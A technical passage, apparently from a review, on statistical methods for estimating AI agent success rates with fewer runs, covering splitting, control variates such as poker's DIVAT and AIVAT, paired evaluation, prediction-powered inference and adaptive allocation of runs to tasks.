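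In a second test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama 3.1 8B complies with harmful requests. They used 1,024 attempts of up to 256 tokens, a checkpoint every 16 tokens and five repeats. The next table compares the hybrid signal's spread with the standard error from the usual formula for 1,024 plain samples, assuming that the reported spreads are standard deviations, as they are in the story test.

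| Type of request | Reference rate | Hybrid estimate | Hybrid spread | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Splitting was no better than plain sampling for the two more common events, but it cut the variance to about a fifth for the rarest. With only five repeats, these variance estimates are rough. Still, plain sampling already works fairly well at rates of a few per cent, so splitting can improve on it less there.

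The weights can also be reused when the definition of the target event changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for a third story after the texts were finished, which made the target event more than six times as common. Rescoring the same texts with the same weights gave an estimate within about 1% of the reference. Two rival methods, which steer the model towards the original target, gave estimates about 60% too low. A tester who repairs a faulty grader could rescore stored agent runs in the same way.

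### Splitting by level instead of by time

The weighted ensemble pauses attempts at set times, while other kinds of splitting pause them when they reach a certain level of progress. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) describes fixed-level splitting, in which the tester chooses the levels in advance. Each attempt continues until it reaches the next level or runs out of time. The tester then copies the attempts that reached the level until the population is back to full size. As in the milestone method, the estimate is the product of the success rates for each level.

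If no attempt reaches a level, there are no runs left to copy and the estimate is zero. With 20 attempts that each have a 5% chance of reaching the level, this happens 36% of the time. López avoids this by making attempts until enough have reached the level, which introduces a small bias because the stopping point depends on the results.

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets each level from the scores of the current attempts, so that a chosen fraction always passes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies it to the internal activations of small language models. The idealised method is unbiased, but this version draws new activations from a fitted approximation of the real ones, so errors in the fit can bias the estimate.

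Subset simulation also sets its levels from the scores, but it creates new samples by making small random changes to the survivors and keeping those that stay above the level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Each prompt has a fixed answer in that set-up, so the probability is over prompts, whereas an agent's success rate on one task is over repeated runs. Applying the method to repeated runs would mean making small changes to the random numbers behind the agent's words and its environment, and testers of hosted models can rarely control those numbers.

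| Method | When it reallocates attempts | What happens to the others | Where new attempts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | At set times | Some continue with larger weights | Copies continue with fresh randomness |
| Fixed-level splitting | At levels chosen in advance | They drop out | Copies continue with fresh randomness |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | At levels set from current scores | They drop out | Copies continue, or change slightly |
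| Subset simulation | At levels set from current scores | They drop out | Survivors change slightly |

The weighted ensemble is useful for agents because it doesn't require them to follow a particular route. A run that never looks promising but still succeeds counts with its full weight. A method based on levels would count that run as a failure unless the tester gives every success the top score.

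### What would agents require?

To copy an agent's run, the tester has to save and restore everything that affects the rest of the run, including files, running programs, the agent's message history and the time it has left. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes environments that allow this, such as a read-only database, from those that do not, such as a Docker container (an isolated software environment) whose files change with every command. Snapshots of a whole virtual machine could solve the problem for self-contained tasks, but they can't restore a live website or take back an email, and two copies that share one online account could interfere with each other.

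The copies must also continue with fresh randomness, because if all four repeat the same random choices, they provide no more information than one. A tester should check that the copies diverge, especially at temperature 0 or when a server stores and reuses earlier replies.

The number of attempts could be the biggest obstacle. At $11 a run, an ensemble of 14,336 attempts would cost about $158,000 for one task. Estimating success rates of one in a hundred or a thousand takes fewer attempts than the story test did, but enough of them must still reach each promising state. The attempts in an ensemble also share ancestors, so the usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply. Repeating the whole ensemble several times is a simple way to measure the error, but it leaves less of the budget for each ensemble.

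The tests of these estimators described here used text generation, with no tools or changing environment. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) copied and dropped runs of tool-using agents, but to get better results rather than to estimate a success rate. It ran 15 attempts at a time on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, used a value model to decide which to copy, and kept the attempt with the highest reward.

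On the shopping tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.49 with copying, compared with 0.40 for the best of 15 independent attempts. On the crafting tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 0.79 with copying and 0.89 without. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the value model was trained on GPT-5.1 runs that varied too little, and that it dropped some good runs as a result. In a weighted ensemble, the same mistake would make the estimate noisier but not biased.

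## How do control variates remove luck from a score?

A control variate corrects the scores of ordinary finished runs for luck, whereas splitting changes which runs a tester makes. Most of the evidence comes from poker, where researchers have used the method since 2006 to tell good players from lucky ones.

### How large should the correction be?

As before, Y is the outcome of a run, X is a signal with a known average μ, and the corrected score is Y − c(X − μ). Its variance is

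Var(Y) + c²Var(X) − 2c Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) is positive if X and Y tend to be high in the same runs. The middle term is noise that the correction adds, and the last term is luck that it cancels. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best choice,

c = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X),

and substituting this into the formula leaves a variance of

(1 − ρ²)Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

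A weakly correlated signal removes little variance, because the fraction removed is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 removes 9% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25% and 0.9 removes 81%. Halving the number of runs needed takes a correlation of about 0.71, and cutting the runs to a tenth takes about 0.95. The tester doesn't need to find the best c exactly, since any value between zero and twice the best c lowers the variance, though values outside that range raise it.

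### A correction for one chance event

Suppose an agent has to book a room on a simulated website, and the test software takes the site down at random in 30% of runs. The agent succeeds 80% of the time when the site is up. When it is down, the agent finds another way 20% of the time. The success rate is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Before the software decides whether the site is up, the agent's chance of success is 0.62. Afterwards it is 0.8 if the site is up and 0.2 if it is down. If the site is up, the agent has gained 0.18 through luck, so the tester subtracts 0.18 from the run's score. If the site is down, the agent has lost 0.42 through luck, so the tester adds 0.42.

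| Website | Result | Probability | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Success | 0.56 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Up | Failure | 0.14 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Down | Success | 0.06 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Down | Failure | 0.24 | 0 | 0.42 |

The corrected scores average 0.62 whether the site is up or down, so the overall mean stays at 0.62. The variance falls from 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 to 0.16, which makes 100 corrected runs as informative as 147 uncorrected ones. A corrected score can be negative or greater than 1, so it is useful only as part of an average.

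The remaining 0.16 comes from luck after the event. Scoring each run by its true chance of success just after the event would instead remove the 0.16 and keep the 0.0756 that comes from the website.

### Corrections along a whole run

A long run can contain many chance events, and the tester can correct for each of them. Let Vₜ be a value model's estimate of the chance of success just after event t. Let Aₜ be the average of its estimates over all the ways event t could have gone, weighted by their known probabilities. The corrected score is

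Y + Σ (Aₜ − Vₜ).

*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) calls this the advantage sum. Aₜ − Vₜ averages zero over the possible results of event t, whatever happened earlier in the run, so the whole sum averages zero. The probabilities of those results can depend on what the agent did earlier, as long as the tester knows the probabilities. The tester also doesn't have to choose c, because the value model already gives each event's effect in units of the outcome.

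This argument never assumes that the value model is right. The next table applies four value models to the website example.

| Estimate if up | Estimate if down | Correction if up | Correction if down | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 0.2 (true) | −0.18 | +0.42 | 0.62 | 0.160 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0.62 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.03 | +0.07 | 0.62 | 0.213 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.18 | −0.42 | 0.62 | 0.462 |

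The model with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 is far too optimistic. A tester who used its estimates in place of the outcomes would report a success rate of 87%, but using them as a correction leaves the mean at 62% and slightly lowers the variance. The last model has the two cases the wrong way round and nearly doubles the variance, but it doesn't shift the mean either.

Wrong probabilities are more dangerous. If the software takes the site down in 40% of runs but the tester believes it is 30%, the true success rate is 56%. Scores corrected with the true values of 0.8 and 0.2 would still average 62%, however many runs the tester did.

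Zinkevich and colleagues also prove that the true value function gives the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator, and that a nearly correct one comes close. Every unbiased estimator that relies on the same known probabilities is an advantage sum for some value function. So a tester who wants less variance without bias needs either a better value model or more events with known probabilities.

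### Telling skill from luck in poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then reveals five shared cards in stages, with betting in between. The cards are dealt at random with known probabilities, and luck has a large effect on the results. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) gives the example of a two-player game where a player's result on one hand has a standard deviation of about $6. Measuring the player's average result to within five cents would take more than 50,000 hands.

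Matches against people are rarely long enough to separate skill from luck. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player poker against four professionals over seven days. According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

One simple way to reduce luck is to deal the same cards twice with the players' positions swapped. The organisers of the Claudico match did this with pairs of professionals in separate rooms, because one person would have remembered the cards. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes the improvement as modest. Once the players act differently in the two versions of a hand, they no longer face the same situations, so luck affects the score again.

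Another approach is to compare each decision with the best one in hindsight, when all the cards are visible. Billings and Kan report in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* that they had used such a tool since 2001 and found it unreliable. It penalised players for betting on a strong hand whenever the opponent had a stronger one, which the players could not have known.

Billings and Kan replaced it with DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (the D is for Darse, Billings's first name). Its value model is the expected result if, from that point on, both players bet according to the strength of their cards and never bluffed. This would be a poor way to play, but the advantage sum only requires a rough estimate of who is ahead.

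In one DIVAT example, Alfred has an ace and a king, and Betty has a seven and a six. With one card to come, Alfred would win with 40 of the 44 possible cards. If there were no more betting, he would gain an average of 5.7 small bets (the standard bet in the early rounds). The last card is one of the other four, which turns this into a loss of 7. Alfred then loses 4 more in the final round of betting, for a total loss of 11. But the simple policy would also have lost those last 4, and Alfred had bet well earlier, so his decisions score about 1.2 small bets better than the policy's under DIVAT.

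Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on two matches. In 70,000 hands of a program against itself, it reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 small bets per hand to 2.1, so a tester would need 5.7 times fewer hands for the same precision. In 10,000 hands between an expert and the program, the standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 2.0, which reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 7.2. After the first 500 hands of that match, a tester could not conclude from the raw winnings that the expert was the better player (p = 0.23), but could from the DIVAT scores (p < 0.0001).

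### Learning the value model from past games

DIVAT depends on expert knowledge of one kind of poker. White and Bowling's method, MIVAT, instead learns the value model from records of earlier hands. It describes each situation with a few numbers, such as the strength of each player's cards multiplied by the size of the pot, and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them. It sets the weights to minimize the variance of the corrected scores on the training hands. White and Bowling then measured the variance on separate test hands.

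| Game | Standard deviation, raw | Standard deviation, MIVAT | Saving in hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, fixed bets | 5.67 | 2.39 | 82% |
| Two players, no limit on bets | 42.3 | 32.4 | 41% |
| Six players, fixed bets | 28.0 | 22.9 | 33% |

In the two-player game with fixed bets, MIVAT did almost as well as DIVAT, which had a standard deviation of 2.24 on the same hands. The gains in the other two games were smaller. White and Bowling suggest that their descriptions of the situations left out important information, such as the betting and the positions of the remaining players.

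Training the value model on hands from a different population of players slightly reduced precision. On hands between a program and people, the standard deviation was 2.17 with a value model trained on such hands and 2.25 with one trained on matches between programs.

### AIVAT also corrects for the agent's own choices

MIVAT corrects only for the cards, but good poker players also randomise their actions, because an opponent could exploit a predictable player. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), by Burch and colleagues, treats these random choices as chance events too. This requires the probability the player gave to each possible action, which a poker program can supply but a person can't.

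Suppose a program raises with probability 0.25 and calls (matches the opponent's bet) with probability 0.75. The value model estimates that raising would win 8 chips on average and calling would win 4, so the average before the choice is 5 chips. If the program raises, the tester subtracts 3 from its winnings, and if it calls, the tester adds 1. This correction doesn't hide bad play, because it averages zero under the program's own probabilities, and a program that often chooses bad actions has a low average before the choice.

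AIVAT also uses the hidden cards. The opponent can't see the program's private cards, so it would have acted the same way if the program had held different ones and made the same bets. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to make those bets with them. Burch and Bowling published this technique, called imaginary observations, with two other colleagues in 2008.

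Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit poker, in which a program played against itself.

| Method | Standard deviation (chips) | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so the same precision took about 90% fewer hands. It did this with a crude value model, taken from a simplified version of the game that grouped most card situations together. The reduction was about the same when the program played a much stronger opponent, even though the value model still came from the weaker program.

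A better value model can remove almost all the luck. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game with one private card per player, Burch and colleagues could calculate nearly exact values. The standard deviation fell from 3.5 chips to 0.006, even though AIVAT used only one player's strategy. When the opponent called or raised at random, the values were no longer accurate, and the standard deviation fell only from 5.8 to 1.4. Adding corrections for the opponent's choices raised it to 1.8. Correcting for more events can therefore add noise if the value model's estimates for them are wrong.

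### How a losing total became evidence of superhuman play

The best-known use of AIVAT is the 2019 evaluation of Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit poker that Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. Even top professionals commonly lose money over that many hands through bad luck alone, according to Facebook (2019), which helped develop Pluribus.

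Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus's raw result was also a loss, of 70 milli-big-blinds per hand with a standard error of 88. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of a big blind, which is a forced bet at the start of each hand. After correction with AIVAT, the result was a win of 48 with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm concluded that Pluribus was stronger than the professionals.

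The gap of 118 between the two results is consistent with ordinary luck. If the corrected score is unrelated to the luck that AIVAT removed, that luck has a standard deviation of about √(88² − 25²) ≈ 84 over a match of this length. Pluribus was therefore about 1.4 standard deviations unlucky, and roughly one player in twelve would have luck at least that bad.

The corrected result is good but not overwhelming evidence. It is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which gives p = 0.028 in the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used. A two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. But reaching the same standard error with raw winnings would have taken about 124,000 hands, or around five months at the pace of the match.

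In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. As a further control variate, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result from the human's (*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). The copy's true average must be zero because it plays against five identical opponents. Pluribus won by 32 milli-big-blinds per hand, with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014).

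AIVAT revealed little about the individual professionals in the first match, because nobody knew the probabilities behind their choices. Kim and Sandholm analyzed the same 10,000 hands without Pluribus's probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. Using White and Bowling's method, they reduced the standard error from 88 to 85, whereas the full AIVAT correction reduced it to 25. The two corrections used different value models, so the missing probabilities may not explain the whole difference. Language models also draw their words from probabilities, though testers can't always see those probabilities.

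### What if the tester fits the value model to the results?

The proof that any value model is safe assumes that the tester chooses the model without looking at the runs it will correct. Kim and Sandholm showed how badly the method can fail otherwise. They gave the value model a separate adjustable number for every situation that occurred or could have occurred in the Pluribus match, then set these numbers to minimise the variance of the corrected scores on the same hands.

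All 14 players, Pluribus and 13 professionals, then appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 milli-big-blinds per hand, with most standard errors below 70. Poker players regard a win rate of 100 as immense, and the players can't all win, because every chip one player wins comes from another.

Next, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the numbers to make a chosen player look as good or as bad as possible. After ten rounds of adjustment, they could make any of the 14 players a highly significant winner or loser. Pluribus's score, for example, was 93 standard errors above zero with one value model and 95 below with another.

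For example, suppose a run failed after an event that had a 1% chance and occurred in no other run. The tester sets the value after that event to −1.01 and the value after every alternative to 0. The average before the event is then about −0.01, so the correction adds about 1, and the failure now scores the same as a success. Over all the runs that might have happened, this correction still averages zero, because the other 99% would each lose about 0.01. But the tester chose it after seeing which event happened. With enough rare events, a tester can move every score to whatever single number they like, which also makes the variance tiny.

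Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to freeze the value model before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published result that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. White and Bowling also followed the rule by using separate hands for training and testing.

If there are too few runs to set some aside, a tester can split them into ten parts and correct each part with a value model trained on the other nine, so that no run influences its own correction. Kim and Sandholm used this procedure in their other experiments.

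The corrections should average about zero, so comparing the raw and corrected averages can also reveal a serious problem. In the first of these demonstrations, the fitted result for Pluribus was 2,132 above its raw result, about 24 times the raw standard error. But this check can't detect a distortion of only one or two standard errors, which could still turn an unclear result into a significant one.

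### Giving less weight to uncertain corrections

Some value models also estimate the uncertainty of each value. Kim and Sandholm use these estimates to calculate the variance of each hand's corrected score, then average the scores, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. A hand therefore counts for less when its correction depends on a situation whose value is more uncertain.

On the Pluribus hands, weighting the correction lowered the standard error from 99 to 75, so the same precision takes 43.0% fewer hands than with the unweighted correction. However, the unweighted correction was worse than no correction at all. Its value model was trained on only 1,000 hands at a time because computing power was limited. Compared with the raw winnings, which had a standard error of 88, the weighted correction needs about 27% fewer hands.

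Weighting can also bias the result, even if every single correction is unbiased. Suppose half of a player's hands have small pots, win 100 on average and get a weight of 1. The other half have large pots, lose 200 on average and get a weight of 0.25, because large pots are harder to predict. The player's true average is −50, but the weighted average is

(1 × 100 + 0.25 × (−200))/(1 + 0.25) = +40.

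For a large number of hands, the bias is the covariance between the weights and the corrected scores, divided by the average weight. It is zero only if the weights are uncorrelated with the corrected scores.

Kim and Sandholm argue that this holds for their value models because the models' statistical assumptions make the estimated uncertainty independent of the estimated value. For their main model, the estimated bias was only 3 milli-big-blinds per hand. But for two other models, which they say satisfy the same assumptions, it was 80. The weights lowered the standard error of those models from 83 to 74 and moved the estimated win rate from −80 to about 0. If the bias is 80, the typical total error is √(74² + 80²) ≈ 109, above the 88 for raw winnings.

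## Which variance corrections work for language-model agents?

Control variates suit poker because everyone knows the odds of each card, and a program can calculate with little computation what any other card would have been worth. Agent tasks rarely have either property. Nobody knows the probability that a search engine returns a misleading page, and the only sure way to find out what would have happened after a different command is to execute it and let the agent continue.

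### What can replace known odds?

The agent's own choices are the easiest chance events to correct for, because the tester can query the model again. If the agent picks one of three tools, the logged probability of each tool is enough for a correction like AIVAT's. But most actions are free text, such as long shell commands, which have too many alternatives to list.

The tester can instead sample alternative commands without executing them. Suppose a value model rates the agent's chosen command at 0.5. The tester asks the agent for its next command four more times, with the same history and settings, and the value model rates these four at 0.3 on average. The agent's choice was then lucky by about 0.2, so the tester subtracts that from the outcome. All five commands come from the same distribution, so the correction averages zero even if the ratings are wrong, as long as the tester fixed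 the value model beforehand. With perfect ratings, K alternatives remove a share 1 − 1/K of the variance due to that choice, so four remove three-quarters of it.

Another substitute is to save the run's state and continue from it several times. Take the earlier example, where the agent's chance of success after an hour is 0.6 or 0.2, and suppose a full run takes two hours. The average outcome of k continuations from the one-hour mark has variance

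0.04 + 0.20/k.

Two continuations take three hours in total and give 0.14, while three hours of separate runs would give 0.16. With four continuations the advantage shrinks to 6%, because any luck in the shared first hour affects all four.

The tester can also correct a score using a quantity whose average over the whole task set is known. Suppose an agent attempts a random 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. Other agents solved 55% of those 100 but only 50% of all 500, so the sample was easier than average and the tester can lower the score accordingly. If the agent attempts all 500 tasks, there is no sampling difference to correct. *HERO* (2026) applies the same idea to features of the prompts, using averages from large earlier evaluations, which works only if the new prompts come from the same population as the old ones.

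### Giving both agents the same tasks

Suppose that in a large population of tasks, two agents both succeed 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Each has an overall success rate of 50%, so its outcome on a random task has variance 0.25. If the agents attempt different random tasks, the difference between their outcomes has variance 0.50. If they attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels and only the variance from luck in the two runs remains, which is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The comparison then needs 64% fewer tasks.

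This gain applies to conclusions about the wider population of tasks. If the tester only wants to know which agent is better on a fixed benchmark, and both agents attempt all of it, the choice of tasks adds no variance. The variance is then 0.18 per task with or without pairing.

Readers can't always tell which of these two questions a published error bar is meant to answer. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 booking tasks. The success rate rose from 53.4% (standard error 3.3 points) to 62.7% (standard error 3.5 points). If the two versions had attempted different tasks, the 9.3-point gap would have a standard error of 4.8 points, but Milletarì and Kundu report 1.1. Random variation between runs would alone produce a standard error of that size with 20 runs per task, so the figure probably applies to these 104 tasks and not to booking tasks in general.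 The measured success rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on 24. If the true effect of training varies that much between tasks, the standard error for booking tasks in general is larger.

Pairing also doesn't make related tasks independent. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

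### Can two agents share the same luck?

Two agents on the same task can still face different random events, such as a tool failing for only one of them. With common random numbers, the tester gives both agents the same random events. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines such a pair as two runs that share the starting state and the environment's randomness, while each model samples its own words. Each agent must still face the same distribution of events as it would if tested alone.

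Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much of the variance in an agent's reward comes from luck in the environment. A 2-billion-parameter model handled requests in a simulated back office, where each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. On 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight fault schedules and ran the model eight times under each. The fault schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% after.

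If λ is this share, the difference between two runs of the same agent has variance

2(1 − λ)Var(Y)

when they share a schedule, compared with 2Var(Y) when they don't. At λ = 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. But sharing a schedule makes the estimate of a single agent's success rate worse. Eight runs under one schedule are then worth only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent runs. A tester should therefore draw a new schedule for each run of one agent, and reuse it only for the matching run of the other agent.

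Sakib mainly asked whether pairing helps a model learn, and neither of the two main tests met the target set in advance. The variance formula also applies to evaluation because it concerns only rewards. But Sakib compared runs of the same model, and when the agents differ, pairing removes only the luck that affects both. An agent that recovers from every fault does equally well under all fault schedules, so pairing it with a fragile agent does not reduce variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) states the general condition that outcomes under the same random seed must be positively correlated.

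The luck shares may also be unusually high, because Sakib chose the faults to have a noticeable effect. In a sealed coding task without random faults, nearly all the luck comes from the model's sampling, and sharing the environment doesn't change that.

Pairing can also fail because the runs diverge. A typical simulator takes its random numbers from a single stream, so one extra tool call by one agent shifts every later number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulated epidemics, where one extra infection changes the random numbers used for later events. The remedy is to tie each number to a particular event. In Sakib's simulator, the second attempt to read a given order gets the same number in both runs, whatever else the agents have done and however they word the request.

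Even then, some events happen in only one of the runs, and the same number can have different effects. A rate limit, for example, depends on the agent's earlier calls. Pairing probably cancels less luck as runs get longer and have more time to diverge, but Sakib did not measure this. Sakib's evaluations gave every model the same fault schedules, as a tester would, but the paper doesn't report how much precision this added.

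A tester who controls the models can also make them share sampling randomness. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) cites work by Benz and colleagues in which this gave the same benchmark conclusions with fewer samples, although it could change rankings based on pairwise comparisons. Two versions of an agent might write the same words at first, but once they issued different commands, they would be reading different results.

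### Comparisons as a control variate

For mathematics and science questions, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, propose a control variate that the tester can sample as often as needed. Helper models write two solutions to a question, and the model under test chooses the better one. A separate language model then uses the question, the solutions and the choice to predict whether the tested model will answer correctly. The tester makes eleven such comparisons for each question and calculates

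Y − τ₁ + (τ₂ + … + τ₁₁)/10,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and τⱼ is the prediction from comparison j. Since all the comparisons come from the same process, the correction averages zero. The predictor must not have learned from the answers it corrects.

Dong and colleagues estimated ten models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, from 50 of the questions. The correction moved all ten estimates closer to the full-set scores and reduced the average error from 5.2 points to 2.3. For five models, they also tested the corrected estimate, using one answer and eleven comparisons per question, against an estimate from twelve answers per question. The corrected estimate was closer for four of the five.

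These gains are hard to reconcile with the method's theory, which requires that, for a given question, the comparison is related to whether the model's answer is right. Dong and colleagues argue that this holds because the same model produces both. But if the eleven comparisons are interchangeable, the correction averages zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it adds noise without cancelling any luck in the answer. It also can't correct for an easy sample of questions, because it averages zero on every question. The method works in their simulation because the answer and the helper solutions share a random term, which separate calls to real models wouldn't have. Measuring the spread of the estimates over many random sets of 50 questions would show whether the gain is real.

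The obstacle is greater for agents, because a comparison reflects a run's luck only if the agent makes it during the run, given everything it has seen so far. The tester would have to repeat the run to find the average result of such a comparison. Sampling alternatives for a single command avoids this, because the tester repeats only one model call.

### A few verified outcomes and many cheap judgements

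Prediction-powered inference (PPI) helps when a tester has many runs but can afford to check only a few of them carefully. A cheap judge, usually a language model, scores all N runs, and experts check a random n. With f for the judge's score and Y for the expert's label, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f),

where the second sum covers only the checked runs. If the judge passes 60% of 1,000 runs, and is 8 points too generous on the 100 that experts checked, the estimate is 52%. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A common version multiplies the judge's scores by a weight, which plays the same role as c in a control variate and can be close to zero if the judge is useless.

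*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) tested prediction-powered inference (PPI) on R-Judge, 568 recorded agent conversations that experts had labelled as safe or unsafe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5% as unsafe, compared with the experts' 52.5%, and its verdicts correlated with the expert labels at 0.59. With PPI, 100 expert labels were as informative as 143 without it. Handling the five application areas separately raised the 143 to 157, and checking more of the conversations where the judge was unsure gave 148.

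PPI reduces the expert time needed for labeling, but not the number of runs. If a program checks the outcome, labeling takes almost no effort and most of the resources go to the run. A tester could use unfinished runs as the unlabeled data and finished runs as the labeled data, but the gain may be tiny. In the two-state example, even perfect forecasts and unlimited prefixes would lower the variance only from 0.24/n to 0.20/n. If a full run takes eight hours and a prefix takes one, the best division of the tester's time lowers the variance by less than 1%. Replacing the outcome with the same forecasts made each run six times as informative, but only because the tester trusted the forecasts without checking them.

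The checked runs must also come from the agent under test. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with expert labels. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third, which includes runs that hit the step limit. Other differences between the runs may explain part of this drop.

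Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. The first makes short runs, and the judge passes 85% of its successes. The second makes long runs, and the judge passes 40% of its successes. If the judge never passes a failure, the agents score 42.5% and 20%. A tester who measured the judge only on the first agent would divide both scores by 0.85 and report success rates of 50% and 24%.

Ameur and colleagues tested such a reused correction on four partly simulated agents. Its estimates were off by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Having experts check a random sample of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. This works even if the judge's errors depend on length, because the tester controls which runs the experts see.

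Testers who watch the results come in may want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals were recalculated after every run, and they contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of cases. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5% of cases, but they were wider.

### Giving more runs to the noisiest tasks

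A tester can make fewer runs on tasks that the agent almost always passes or fails, because their outcomes hardly vary. Neyman allocation gives a task with success rate p a number of runs proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of one outcome. The tester still weights every task equally, so the score's meaning doesn't change.

If half the tasks have a success rate of 50% and half have 1%, the first group gets five times as many runs per task, and the variance of the score falls by 31%. The pairing example would show no gain, because outcomes have the same variance at success rates of 90% and 10%.

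*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how imprecise equal allocation can be. With 32 runs on each problem of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 95% interval for one small model was still ±1.85 points. Halving the interval's width would take about 128 runs per problem.

The tester doesn't know the success rates in advance, so Shen and colleagues begin with a pilot of a few runs on every task and use the results to allocate the rest. A short pilot can mislead because an agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing all of its first four runs, which would make the task look as if it had no noise. The method therefore combines information from all the tasks to estimate how noisy each one is, and gives every task at least one new run. It averages the pilot and the later runs separately and combines the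 two averages with a weight fixed in advance, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

The table gives the average variance over 107 combinations of model and benchmark, as a percentage of the variance with equal allocation.

| Runs per task | Speculative Evaluation | If the success rates were known |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 66.4% | 39.3% |

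If the average gain at 32 runs applied to the AIME example, the interval would shrink from 1.85 points to about 1.6. At eight runs, which is already more than most testers can manage on a long agent task, the method isn't worth using. It took 11% longer than equal allocation, partly because it has to wait for the pilot, while adding runs to every task gave about the same precision and took only 4% longer.

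Results from an earlier version of the agent could replace the pilot. If they are out of date, the tester may divide the runs less efficiently, but the estimate's average won't change. Tasks also differ in cost, which Shen and colleagues leave to future work. The standard formula makes the number of runs proportional to √(p(1 − p)/cost), so an eight-hour task should get about a third as many runs as an equally noisy one-hour task.

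Dropping tasks saves more but changes what the score measures. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks that agents had solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. Across eight agent benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Predictions of the agents' scores were less reliable when the harness changed.

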